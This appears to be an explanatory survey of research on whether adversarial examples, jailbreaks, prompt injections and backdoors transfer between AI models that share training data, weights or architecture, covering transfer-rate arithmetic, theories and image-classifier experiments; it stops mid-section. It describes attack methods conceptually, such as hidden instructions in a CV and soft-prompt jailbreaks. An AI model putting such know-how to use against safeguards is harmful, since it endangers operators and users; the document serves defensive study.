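# Whether a vulnerability in one AI model extends to others that share its data or architecture, and how reports should say so

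## What it means for a vulnerability to carry over to another model

A company runs a customer-service chatbot on one AI model and learns that researchers have bypassed the safeguards of another developer's model. It has to decide whether to take the chatbot offline, test it, or change nothing. The right choice depends on what kind of attack the researchers used and what the two models have in common.

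Security researchers say an attack *transfers* when it was built or found on one model and also works, unchanged, on another. They find the attack on the *source model* and then try it on the *target model*. The observation goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which reported that many of the handwritten-digit images altered to mislead one neural network also misled others, even networks trained on a separate set of images.

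A *vulnerability* is a condition that could lead to harm or a breach of policy, and an *incident* is an event in which that harm or breach has happened. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of the forms people use to report AI faults, makes much the same distinction, with "flaw" as the broadest term. An incident at another firm is therefore at most a hint that one's own model has a vulnerability.

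### What goes into a trained model

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in a picture or text as numbers, multiplies and adds them in many successive layers, and outputs a label or the next piece of text. The *architecture* is the plan of that calculation, which specifies the number and type of layers and how they connect. It doesn't specify the *weights*, the numbers to multiply by, of which there are often billions. Training starts with random weights or a copy of an earlier model's, and adjusts them step by step until the outputs fit the *training data*. These learned weights, which no programmer wrote, determine what the model does.

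Language models go through several rounds of training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates *pre-training*, in which a model picks up general patterns from large amounts of data, from *fine-tuning*, which adapts the result to a particular job. Safety training is a later round that teaches a model to refuse certain requests. The trained model then runs alongside ordinary software. A *tokeniser* cuts text into numbered pieces that the model can process. A safety filter, if the operator has one, screens what goes in or comes out. Other code connects the model to web pages, mailboxes or databases.

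### The main kinds of attack

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy's group added barely visible patterns to a set of photographs, and a leading image classifier of the time then labelled every one of them an ostrich. That attack was *targeted*, meaning it aimed at one chosen wrong output, while an *untargeted* attack accepts any wrong output. The two can transfer at very different rates, so "the attack transferred" is ambiguous unless the report says which kind was used. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) altered 100 images to mislead ResNet-152, an image classifier with 152 layers, and tried them on the related 50-layer ResNet-50. The untargeted versions misled ResNet-50 on 82 images, but the targeted versions produced the chosen label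 on only one. The same group greatly raised the targeted figure by building each attack against several models at once.

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that a user writes to get a language model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in material that an AI system will process, to turn the system against its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate whose CV contains invisible text telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection, and use "prompt injection" to cover instructions typed in by a user as well.

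A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of a picture. One way to plant it is *data poisoning*, which means altering training data so that models trained on it acquire a flaw. To find out whether other models have the same backdoor, one asks who else received the tampered weights or data. Adversarial examples and jailbreaks exploit weaknesses that nobody planted, so the question for them is whether two models picked up the same weakness separately.

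### What two systems can share

"A similar model" can mean at least six things.

The closest relation between models is descent, as when two firms download a developer's published weights and fine-tune them for their own customers. A model's *lineage* is the record of which earlier models it came from and whether by fine-tuning, by merging several models' weights, by compression, or by distillation, which trains a new model on an older one's outputs. Unlike the other methods, distillation may produce a model that shares no weights with the older one.

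Two firms can also share only training data. Suppose each trains its own model design from scratch on the same public collection of web text. If someone has poisoned pages in that collection, both firms' training data contains the poisoned pages.

Two models may instead share an architecture. For example, one firm might train a published network design on chest X-rays while another trains the same design on road signs. The two networks would have the same structure but unrelated weights.

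People confuse sharing an architecture with sharing weights, but the two support very different conclusions. If two firms run the same weights file with the same settings, both models process an input identically, so an attack that works on one works on the other until someone changes the weights or settings. A shared architecture doesn't guarantee this. Szegedy and colleagues tested two digit classifiers that had the same architecture and training data but different weights, because one training setting differed. Images altered to mislead the first gave the second an error rate of 11.7%, compared with 10% on unaltered images, so almost nothing had carried over. Images altered to mislead the second gave the first an error rate of 87.1%. Those alterations were larger, so the two figures are not a clean comparison, but the classifiers shared an architecture and training data in both tests.

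A shared design family is also a poor guide to whether attacks will transfer between two particular models. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, attacks built on a network of a quite different design misled ResNet-50 on 83 of 100 images, compared with 82 and 79 for attacks built on two other ResNets. Those differences mean little with only 100 images, and a far larger test did find that sharing an architecture increases transfer on average. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 programs to tell real faces from manipulated ones, using every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pre-training and five sets of training data. They could therefore vary one factor while holding the others fixed, and they found more transfer when the source and target models shared an architecture, pre-training or data. Comparing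 two finished products could not have separated these effects.

The other three relations involve shared components. If two language models from rival developers use the same tokeniser, an attack that exploits an odd way it splits text could work on both. Two companies may put the same commercial safety filter in front of unrelated models. A prompt that gets past the filter at one company will also get past it at the other, but it still has to work on the model behind the filter. Two products may also use the same library to fetch web pages for unrelated models.

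Even the phrase "the same model" can be imprecise. Longpre and colleagues point out that "Claude" covers several model families, versions and modes, which people reach through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warned in *Securing AI*, whose latest reference dates from 2021, that a vulnerability might be unique to one user's model even if others started from the same base model, because systems adapt to their users.

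### A flaw in a model and a bug in a program

The last kind of sharing, a common library, differs from the others because a software bug is in particular lines of code. If version 4.1 of the library has a bug and version 4.2 does not, every firm using 4.1 has the faulty code, whichever model it runs, and can find out by checking the version number. A learned flaw isn't in particular lines of code, and a firm can't check for it by version number. A new version of a model may still have the flaw, and a fine-tuned descendant with its own name and numbering may keep it or lose it.

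Repair also differs. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the site's database. Programmers can fix the underlying flaw by passing the text to the database in a form that it can never execute. Language models have no equivalent fix, because they only predict the next piece of text and have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He concludes that prompt injection may never go away completely. If he is right, the company with the chatbot can assume that its system is vulnerable to prompt injection, as all current language models are. It would still need to test whether a particular hidden text works on that system.

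### Transfer and universality

Headlines about "universal" attacks also cause confusion about transfer, which means working across models. A *universal attack* works across many inputs or tasks, but it may do so on only one model.

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) measured both how well a perturbation works across images and how well it transfers to other models. For each of six image classifiers, they computed one faint pattern to lay over any photograph. The pattern for VGG-19 changed that network's label on 77.8% of 50,000 test images, and changed the labels of the five other networks on between 53.6% and 73.5%. The pattern for ResNet-152 changed its own network's label on 84.0% of the images, but those of the other networks on only 45.5% to 50.5%. It was therefore more universal than the VGG-19 pattern but transferred less. Other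 researchers use "universal" differently. Longpre and colleagues use "universal flaws" to mean flaws that can affect many systems at once.

### Working out a transfer rate

The *transfer rate* is the share of attacks successful on the source that also succeed on the target. People divide by different totals, though, and an invented example shows how much that matters. A team alters 1,000 images that the source classifies correctly. After the alteration, 900 fool the source, and the target misclassifies 360 of those 900. But the target had already misclassified 45 of the 900 before the alteration. It classifies the other 100 images correctly before and after.

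| Errors by the target | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 360 | all 1,000 altered images | 36% |
| 360 | the 900 that fooled the source | 40% |
| 315 (without the 45 earlier errors) | the 855 that fooled the source and that the target first got right | about 37% |
| 315 | all 955 images that the target first got right | about 33% |

All four methods are in use. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) divides by all samples, and *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) divides by the source's failures. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses the third method, and Mamede and colleagues use the fourth. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem of earlier errors by choosing only images that all five of their networks classified correctly. They then reported the target's remaining accuracy, so a low number in their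 results means high transfer.

The choice of method also affects comparisons between experiments. Suppose a weaker attack fools the source on only 450 of the 1,000 images, and 180 of those also fool the target. The first method now gives 18%, half the earlier figure, while the second still gives 40%. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* favors counting only the source's failures because the first method mixes the attack's strength against the source with its ability to carry over. The 18% is more useful to a firm that wants to know how many of an attacker's attempts would succeed.

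The third row also depends on an assumption, because subtracting 45 from 360 is correct only if the target still gets those 45 images wrong after the alteration. If the alteration corrected all 45, the 360 errors would all be new, and the rate would be 360 of 855, or 42%. A team that records the result for each image can count the new errors directly.

None of these figures is evidence of transfer without a control for random noise, because any disturbance of an image causes some errors. Szegedy and colleagues included this control when they altered images to mislead a network with two hidden layers and tested them on other classifiers. A simple, heavily constrained classifier got 21.1% of the altered images wrong, but it also got 21.2% of the unaltered images wrong and between 18.3% and 22.7% of images with random noise, so the attack added nothing. The attack did transfer to a less constrained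 classifier, which got 28.9% of the same altered images wrong, against 6.7% of unaltered images and at most 15.6% under random noise about five times as strong as the attack. For a jailbreak, the matching control is the bare request with no attack around it. If the target answers the bare request anyway, it has a weakness, but not one that transferred from the source model.

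## Theories of why attacks transfer, and when they should not

A transfer rate describes only models that someone has already tested, so a firm that wants to predict whether an attack will work on an untested model needs a theory of why attacks transfer. Most of the theory concerns adversarial examples against image classifiers, because an image is a list of numbers and researchers can calculate the effect of changing those numbers slightly. An account from 2025 also covers jailbreaks.

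### How far two models' gradients agree

Training and attacks both use the *loss*, a number that grows as a model's output gets further from the correct answer. The *gradient* of the loss is a list that gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. It can be drawn as an arrow that points in the direction where the loss rises fastest and whose length is the rate of that rise. An attacker who has a copy of the model shifts the image a short distance in that direction.

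Now suppose the attacker has a copy of the source model only, and shifts the image by a distance *e* along the source's gradient. If *e* is small, the target's loss rises by about

*e* × (length of the target's gradient) × (cosine of the angle between the two gradients).

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. An attacker with a copy of the target would follow the target's own gradient and raise the loss by *e* times that gradient's length. The cosine is therefore the share of this best possible increase that a transferred attack achieves.

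In an image with only two pixels, the source gradient might be (1, 0) and the target gradient (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. An attack that follows the source's gradient brightens the first pixel by *e* and leaves the other alone, which raises the target's loss by 0.6*e*. An attack that follows the target's own gradient brightens the pixels by 0.6*e* and 0.8*e*, which raises the target's loss by 0.36*e* + 0.64*e* = *e*. The attack built on the source therefore has 60% of the effect of the best attack.

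Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this formula and named three quantities that affect transfer. The first is the size of the target's gradient, which limits how much harm any small attack can do, whichever model it came from. The second is alignment, which is the cosine in the formula. They added a third, the variability of the source's loss, which is how much the loss at a given point would change if the source were retrained on a fresh sample of similar data. When variability is high, an attack is likely to exploit a quirk of one training run that other models lack.

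A test of the formula used classifiers trained to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, with 5,900 images for each target model and 5,900 different ones for each source. Transferred attacks came closer to the success of direct ones when the gradients of the source and target were better aligned. Simple source models, whose loss varies less, produced attacks that transferred better on average than those from complex models, even with only a fifth of the source data. Tests on detectors of Android malware mostly agreed. An attacker therefore doesn't need the target's training data if a modest sample of similar data is available.

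For data poisoning intended to lower a model's overall accuracy, the best source models were instead generally about as complex as the target. Some poison built on another model did more damage than poison built on the target itself. The formula can't account for this, since a cosine can't exceed 1. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a smoother source model can guide the attacker's search to a better attack than the target's own jagged loss would.

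The cosine is also the same whichever of the two models is the source, so it can't by itself explain why attacks transfer better in one direction than the other, as Szegedy and colleagues saw between their two digit classifiers. Gradient size, variability or the strength of the attack would have to explain the difference.

### Attacks that transfer between nearly perpendicular gradients

Liu and colleagues found that most of their untargeted attacks transferred between five large image classifiers, which the formula seems to rule out. The average cosine between the classifiers was only 0.01 to 0.04, so by the formula an attack built on one should have had 1% to 4% of its possible effect on another.

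Part of the answer is that a cosine of 0.04 is well above chance. These networks usually take photographs of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which is about 150,000 numbers, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026. The gradients' cosines were about 4 to 15 times that. This was still too little alignment for small attacks to transfer. When the typical alteration was 1.2 to 1.6 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, every attack fooled the network it was built on, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly.

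With alterations roughly 15 to 19 times larger, the other networks got only 5% to 39% right. With random noise of about the same size, they got 67% to 86% right, so the direction of the attack still mattered. Any report that cites these figures should mention that the high transfer in this study was measured with large alterations.

Over such distances the formula becomes unreliable, because the gradient changes along the way. When Liu and colleagues followed VGG-16's gradient away from one photograph, another network, ResNet-152, switched between wrong and right answers several times. They explain transfer through the *decision boundary*, the border between the images a model labels correctly and those it gets wrong. In a flat slice of the space of possible images around one photograph of an anemone fish, the boundaries of all five networks nearly coincided, so a change big enough to cross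 one usually crossed the others. VGG-16 also had a small pocket of errors inside its boundary that the other networks lacked. An attack can reach such a pocket with a small change to the image, but it doesn't transfer. This explanation is plausible, but one slice around one photograph hardly tests it.

### Shared directions, and a data set built to prevent transfer

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured the distances between boundaries across a whole test set of handwritten digits. They moved each image in a straight line and recorded where each model's answer changed. In the attack direction, the source network's boundary was 1.64 units away on average, and the boundaries of the source and target networks were 0.32 units apart. Their attacks moved images 5 units, which took most of them past both boundaries. Adversarial training,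 a defence that adds adversarial examples to the training data, widened the gap between the boundaries only to 0.63.

They also counted the directions in which an attack works. Suppose a fifth of an attack's greatest possible effect is enough to change the label. Then 25 mutually perpendicular directions all work, because the number of such directions is one divided by the square of that fraction, up to the number of pixels. Two models can therefore be vulnerable to the same attack without having parallel gradients, since if each has dozens of working directions, they may share some.

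For two neural networks of the same general type but different depth, the team found an average of 44 such directions on the source, of which 25 also fooled the target. These directions span an *adversarial subspace*, and random mixtures of them fooled the target 89% of the time. Between two convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, only about 2 of 15 directions also fooled the target. Both pairs had learned from the same digits, so the difference can't come from the data.

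Tramèr and colleagues then looked for conditions that would guarantee transfer. For a task with two classes, they took the average image of each class and shifted every image along the line from its own class's average towards the other's. This attack uses no model. They treated each classifier as a first part that turns the image into internal features and a last part that takes a weighted sum of those features. They proved that the shift fools the classifier on at least some inputs if the weights line up well enough with the difference between the class averages, as measured in the features, and the first part turns the shift of the image into roughly a shift along that same difference.

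On 3s and 7s, the shift cut the accuracy of a linear model, which weighs each pixel separately, from 98.2% to 39%. A quadratic model, which can also multiply pairs of pixels, fell from 99.3% to 51%. A convolutional network, whose features don't preserve the shift well enough for the proof to apply, fell only from 99.9% to 76%. For tasks like this, the data and the features explain much of the transfer.

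The team also built a data set on which attacks don't transfer. With ordinary 3s and 7s, attacks transferred between the linear and quadratic models at a rate above 60%. They then added a two-pixel mark to the centre of every image, allowing negative values. The two pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. Neither pixel reveals the class by itself, so the linear model can't use the mark, but the quadratic model can multiply the two pixels and read the class from the sign of the product. Both models remained easy to fool after training, but changing the signs in the mark fooled only the quadratic model, and an ordinary alteration of the digit fooled only the linear one.

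This counterexample shows that an attack on one model may fail on another even when both do the same task well and both are fragile. The two models had seen identical images but relied on different signals in them. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any natural data set behaves this way. Running both models would still offer little protection, because an attacker can combine the two alterations and fool both.

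### Features that are useful but fragile

The mark in the centre pixels predicts the class perfectly, but an attacker can reverse it with a tiny change. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary photographs contain many such signals. They define a *feature* as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label on average, and robust if the correlation survives the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. The outline of a dog's ears is probably robust. A faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of dogs than of cats may also be useful, but an attacker can reverse it without anyone noticing.

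Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model learns both robust and fragile features. Two models trained on data from the same source are likely to learn many of the same fragile features, so an attack that reverses those features misleads both models.

The evidence comes from an experiment with altered photographs. The team took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, and altered each one slightly until a standard model classified it as a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new set looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. The team trained a new model on only this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the same procedure gave 87.9%. The new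 model had apparently learned to recognise real objects from alterations that people can barely see.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the alterations might also contain faint traces of robust features, and estimated that these could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points. The results are harder to explain that way in another version of the experiment, where the wrong label depended on the right one, as if every dog were labeled a cat and every cat a ship. Visible features therefore consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but models trained on those sets still classified 43.7% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and 64.4% of those in the reduced ImageNet.

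Ilyas and colleagues tested the link to transfer by training five architectures on a relabelled set of this kind, made with attacks on a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned the most from it were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. This is consistent with transfer depending on shared fragile features, but five architectures are a small sample, and the ones that learned best may resemble ResNet-50 in other ways.

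The account doesn't cover every attack. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and that can't teach a new model to classify ordinary images, and concluded that some attacks exploit aberrations in a single classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such attacks exist and count the result in their favour, since an attack that exploits no common feature shouldn't transfer. Showing that an attack works on one model therefore doesn't show that it exploits anything other models have learned.

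Models may also share some fragile features more widely than others. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes artefacts of a particular data set from small patterns that occur together with robust features. If that distinction is right, attacks on artefacts should mostly work only on models trained on that data set, while attacks on patterns tied to real objects could also work on models trained on other photographs of the same objects.

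Models trained to ignore fragile features as a defence have fewer features left to rely on, so they might have more of their remaining weaknesses in common. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) examines this by changing one part of a system at a time. It builds an attack on a system with one *purifier*, a component that cleans an image before the classifier processes it, then swaps in a different purifier and keeps the classifier. In systems that handle images and text, it swaps only the image encoder. If the attack still works, the two purifiers or encoders may share a weakness. But the attack could also be exploiting the parts that stayed the same, so a test of this design needs a control for that.

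### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internal representations

None of these accounts explains why images optimised to jailbreak some vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, seemed not to work on others. Schaeffer and colleagues, and separately Rando and colleagues, reported this result in 2024. By contrast, text jailbreaks do transfer between language models, and altered pictures transfer between classifiers.

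Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that whether an attack transfers depends on where it enters the model. An attack on the input can transfer, but an attack on a *representation*, the list of numbers that one layer inside a model passes to the next, transfers only if the two models' representations line up.

The proof compares two networks. The first turns the input into a representation of *H* numbers and multiplies these by a set of weights. The second rotates the representation and rotates the weights to match, so the rotations cancel out. The two networks therefore give the same output for every input, including altered ones, so attacks on the input transfer perfectly.

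Now the attacker adds a change directly to the first network's representation, in the direction of its weights, and then makes the same change in the second network. The second network's weights point in a different direction, so only a fraction of the effect remains, equal to the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights. This is the same calculation as in the gradient formula, applied to the representations instead of the input.

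If the rotation is random, the cosine averages zero and has a variance of 1/*H*. For a representation of 4,096 numbers, a common size in language models, the typical effect on the second network is about 1.2% of the effect on the first, and half the time it is in the opposite direction from what the attacker wants. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a rotation, so they also ran experiments.

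One experiment used ten image classifiers with the same architecture and training data, differing only in the random numbers used in training. The researchers optimised a single alteration to push images from one class to another chosen class. An alteration to the pixels worked about as well on networks they hadn't attacked as on those they had. An alteration to an internal layer mostly failed on the other networks, with some exceptions at the first layer. Optimising it against as many as seven networks at once didn't help, and neither did making it stronger. Sharing both data and architecture was therefore not enough for attacks on internal representations to transfer reliably.

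The language-model experiments used *soft prompts*, lists of numbers that enter the model without going through the tokeniser that processes text. Across the eight models attacked, soft prompts that jailbroke one model overwhelmingly failed on the others, though results varied a good deal between repetitions. The comparison with text jailbreaks is less direct because it relies on an earlier team's experiment with different models.

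One study tested text jailbreaks on 16 vision-language models, building each attack against two and trying it on the other 14. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, so a firm can't assume that an attack on the input will transfer. Success tended to be higher when the models contained the same underlying language model, while a shared image component made little or no difference.

Gupta and colleagues class image jailbreaks as attacks on representations, although a picture is an input in the everyday sense. In the models they studied, a *projector* converts the picture into numbers that the language model processes alongside the text. They reason that, for the language model, the picture amounts to a change in its internal numbers. This fits the failures of 2024, but one could also draw the line between input and representation after seeing which attacks transferred. Measuring how well two models'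 representations line up before testing whether attacks transfer between them is a stricter test.

The team took such measurements on 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, the original plus copies saved while they fine-tuned it on three data sets. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these versions. The average cosine between two versions' representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. The team also used *centred kernel alignment*, a measure of representation similarity, or how far two models' internal representations agree on which inputs are alike. The fine-tuned versions scored above 0.99, but pairs of independent models scored from about 0.4 to 0.99. The overlap is expected because this measure ignores rotations, and a rotation is enough to defeat the attack in the proof. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence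 of exposure unless the report says which measure produced it.

No two of the vision-language models had similar representations of pictures just after the projector. When the team skipped the projector and optimised the numbers that enter the language model, the attacks did transfer. They concluded that the projectors prevent image jailbreaks from transferring. They tested only models with a separate image component, and don't claim that their similarity measures are enough to predict transfer for a given pair of models.

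Their result may also not hold for future models. Huh and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models' representations converge as the models get larger. Gupta and colleagues point out that, if so, attacks on representations could begin to transfer much more widely.

### What to expect from shared data and shared architecture

The theories lead to different expectations for two separately trained models.

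| Theory | If they share data | If they share an architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | More transfer if the data make the gradients point the same way; similar data can be enough | More transfer if the design does so; less if the source's loss varies a lot between training runs |
| Shared boundaries and directions | Transfer when the models' features preserve a simple difference between the classes | Not necessary, but models of different designs may rely on different signals |
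| Useful but fragile features | Transfer likely, even from separate samples of the same kind of data | Matters through its effect on which fragile features a model learns |
| Inputs and representations | Attacks on inputs can transfer; attacks on representations need alignment as well | The same; fine-tuning from a common model gave the alignment, but a common design did not |

None of these theories implies that a shared architecture is enough for an attack to transfer. The chest X-ray and road-sign networks, for instance, are unlikely to learn the same fragile features. Shared data are a better reason to expect transfer, but the marked digits show that even identical data don't guarantee it. Measuring how much each factor matters in practice requires experiments that change one and hold the other fixed.

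## Experiments on image classifiers that vary the data and the architecture

Image classifiers suit such experiments because one team can train dozens of them and control what each pair has in common. Two models may share both training data and architecture, only the data, only the architecture, or neither, but these categories are imprecise. "Different data" usually means different images from one collection, which the same people gathered and labelled in the same way. "Different architectures" can mean two unrelated designs or two members of the same family, such as the ResNets, which differ mainly in depth.

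### Same data and same architecture

The most direct test is to train one design twice on the same images. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, did this with eight classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They built untargeted attacks on a separately trained copy of each classifier and tried them on the original, changing no pixel by more than about 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. On 1,000 images that both copies classified correctly, the attacks fooled the original 86% to 100% of the time with CIFAR-10 and 71% to 100% with CIFAR-100. Each rate is for whichever of three attack methods worked best on that pair.

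Six of the eight classifiers had been pre-trained on a much larger collection of photographs. If a copy and its original started from the same pre-trained weights, their training was not fully separate. The two ordinary ResNets were not pre-trained, and attacks on them transferred to retrained copies least often, at 86% for both on CIFAR-10 and at 71% and 79% on CIFAR-100. Retraining a network with the same design and data therefore defeated 14% to 29% of the attacks.

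Attacks sometimes succeeded at rates this high even when the two designs differed. On CIFAR-10, attacks built on a 56-layer ResNet fooled a 164-layer ResNet on 87% of the images. Small differences mattered more in the *vision transformers*, networks that cut a picture into square patches and combine information across them. Attacks built on a transformer with 16-pixel patches fooled one with 32-pixel patches on 57% of the images, compared with 96% for attacks built on a copy of the 32-pixel version.

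Transfer was much less regular between Szegedy and colleagues' two digit classifiers with the same data and architecture, and there was almost none in one direction. The researchers looked for the smallest alterations that would fool the source model, so even a slight difference in the target model could make an attack fail.

### Same data, different architecture

In the same early experiments, Szegedy and colleagues compared two digit classifiers that differed only in width, with 100 units in each hidden layer of one and 200 in each hidden layer of the other. Attacks carried over between them, but not often. Those built on the narrower network fooled the wider one on 6.6% of the images, and those built on the wider network fooled the narrower one on 20.3%. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network.

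In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) extended attacks beyond neural networks to support vector machines, which draw a boundary between classes as far as possible from the examples on either side, and decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. The attacks largely transferred between models of the same kind, and also between different kinds. A decision tree has no layers and no gradient, so a shared network design can't explain the transfer.

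Better attack methods have since overturned the 2016 finding by Liu and colleagues that targeted attacks built on one large ImageNet network almost never transfer to another. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, altered 1,000 photographs by at most 16 steps per pixel to make a ResNet-50 assign each one to a randomly chosen class. When the attack used the loss on which classifiers normally train, 5% to 41% of the altered photographs also produced the chosen class on eight other convolutional networks. When the attack instead raised the chosen class's raw score, the range was 15% to 78%. DenseNet-121, which has a different design from the source, was the most exposed of the eight, and ResNet-50V2, a revised version of the source, was the least exposed.

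Since 2021, studies of transfer between architectures have most often compared convolutional networks with vision transformers. Mahmood and colleagues included two Big Transfer Models, which are large convolutional networks with the same kind of pre-training as the transformers. On CIFAR-10, attacks built on the Big Transfer Models fooled the transformers on only 5% to 20% of the images, even though both kinds of network had shared data at both stages of training. Attacks built on the transformers fooled the Big Transfer Models on 42.5% to 62%. Because success depended so much on which kind of network the attack was built on, a single figure for transfer between the two would be misleading.

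The ImageNet results from the same study suggest that training history matters as well as design. Attacks built on a ResNet-50 fooled a 152-layer ResNet on 87% of the images, but fooled a Big Transfer Model built on a 50-layer ResNet on only 55%. Attacks built on that Big Transfer Model fooled the ResNet-50 on 25%. The two 50-layer networks have similar layouts. The Big Transfer Model was pre-trained on a larger dataset, but the two also differ in the details of their design and training.

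Input size mattered too. Two transformers had the same design, but one took images 224 pixels wide and the other took images 512 pixels wide. Images altered to fool one also fooled the other 65% of the time in one direction and 43% in the other. The rates were 89% and 91% between the 224-pixel version and a transformer with half as many layers. Naming only the architecture in a report would leave out the difference in input size.

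Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, likewise found that attacks transferred well among transformers of similar structure and among convolutional networks. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tried attacks from eight source models on sixteen targets, using the same 2,000 ImageNet photographs, attack method and limit of 16 steps per pixel throughout. Attacks built on three small convolutional networks cut the accuracy of a large vision transformer from 84% to between 44% and 60%. Attacks built on a small transformer cut it to 34%. The transformer was still the better source, which agrees with the older finding, but that finding is not reassuring, because the 23 to 40 percentage points lost to the convolutional networks' attacks are a serious failure.

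When attacks transfer poorly between two designs, running both and choosing one at random for each input might work as a defence. Mahmood and colleagues tested this with a transformer and a Big Transfer Model. An attacker with copies of both models could combine their gradients, and this attack succeeded on 74% to 92% of attempts, depending on the dataset. The defence worked better against an attacker who had all the training data and could query the system but had no copy of either model. Against that attacker, it classified 57% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, 26 percentage points more than a single model did.

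### Same architecture, different data

To test whether an attack depends on particular training images, Szegedy and colleagues split a collection of handwritten digits into two sets of 30,000 with no image in common. A fairly large share of the images altered to mislead a network trained on one set also misled networks trained on the other, so the attacks evidently did not depend on quirks of individual training images. Because both sets came from the same collection, the experiment did not test whether the attacks would also work on networks trained on digits from another source.

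Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, varied how much training data the source and target models shared. Within each experiment, the two models had the same ResNet architecture and the same number of training images, and shared 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images in the classes that both had learned. The researchers also varied the number of classes in common, since an attacker often doesn't know a company's full list of categories. They measured an attack's success as the fall in the target's accuracy on the shared classes, and averaged five runs of each combination.

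The correlations below test whether attacks succeed more often as the overlap grows, as one would expect. A correlation of 1 means that success rose in step with the overlap, and −1 means that success fell in step as the overlap grew.

| Image collection | Correlation of success with shared images | Correlation of success with shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.32 | 0.82 |
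| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Transfer increased with the number of shared images on three collections and decreased on the fourth. Richards and colleagues have no explanation for the negative correlations. A correlation also does not measure the size of an effect, since a value of 0.82 is compatible with a gain of two percentage points or of forty. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, results varied more from run to run when the two models had fewer classes in common, so an average is a less reliable guide to any one pair of models.

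Some of the disorder in these results seems to come from the classes rather than the images. An ordinary attack makes whatever change most easily fools the source, which may be to push a picture of one dog breed towards another breed that the source recognises. That may not work on a target that wasn't trained on the second breed. To avoid this, Richards and colleagues designed a version that hides a random selection of the source's classes at each step and averages the results, so that the attack can't depend on any single class. With this version, the number of shared classes made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, and success rose steadily with the proportion of images the two models shared. A limited, single-run test on full ImageNet was consistent with this.

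These results are only slightly reassuring for a firm that keeps its training images private. The attacks did worse when the source and target models had no training images in common, but they still worked. The experiments also didn't test two models with the same design and wholly unrelated tasks, such as the chest X-ray and road-sign networks, because every pair learned from one collection and had at least some classes in common.

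### Neither data nor architecture

Early experiments varied both the data and the architecture, but the data differed little because all the images in each experiment came from a single collection. The digit tests by Szegedy's group included networks of different designs trained on separate halves of the collection. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks built on simple classifiers transferred to more complex ones trained on other images of 8s and 9s.

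Springer and colleagues ran a stronger test using CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with short written descriptions. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the class name that fits best, although it never trained on ImageNet's labels. The team built attacks on a ResNet-50 and tried them on two models with a different architecture, a version of CLIP based on the vision transformer ViT-B/32 and an ordinary ViT-B/32 classifier. Only the ordinary classifier had learned the same ImageNet task as the ResNet-50.

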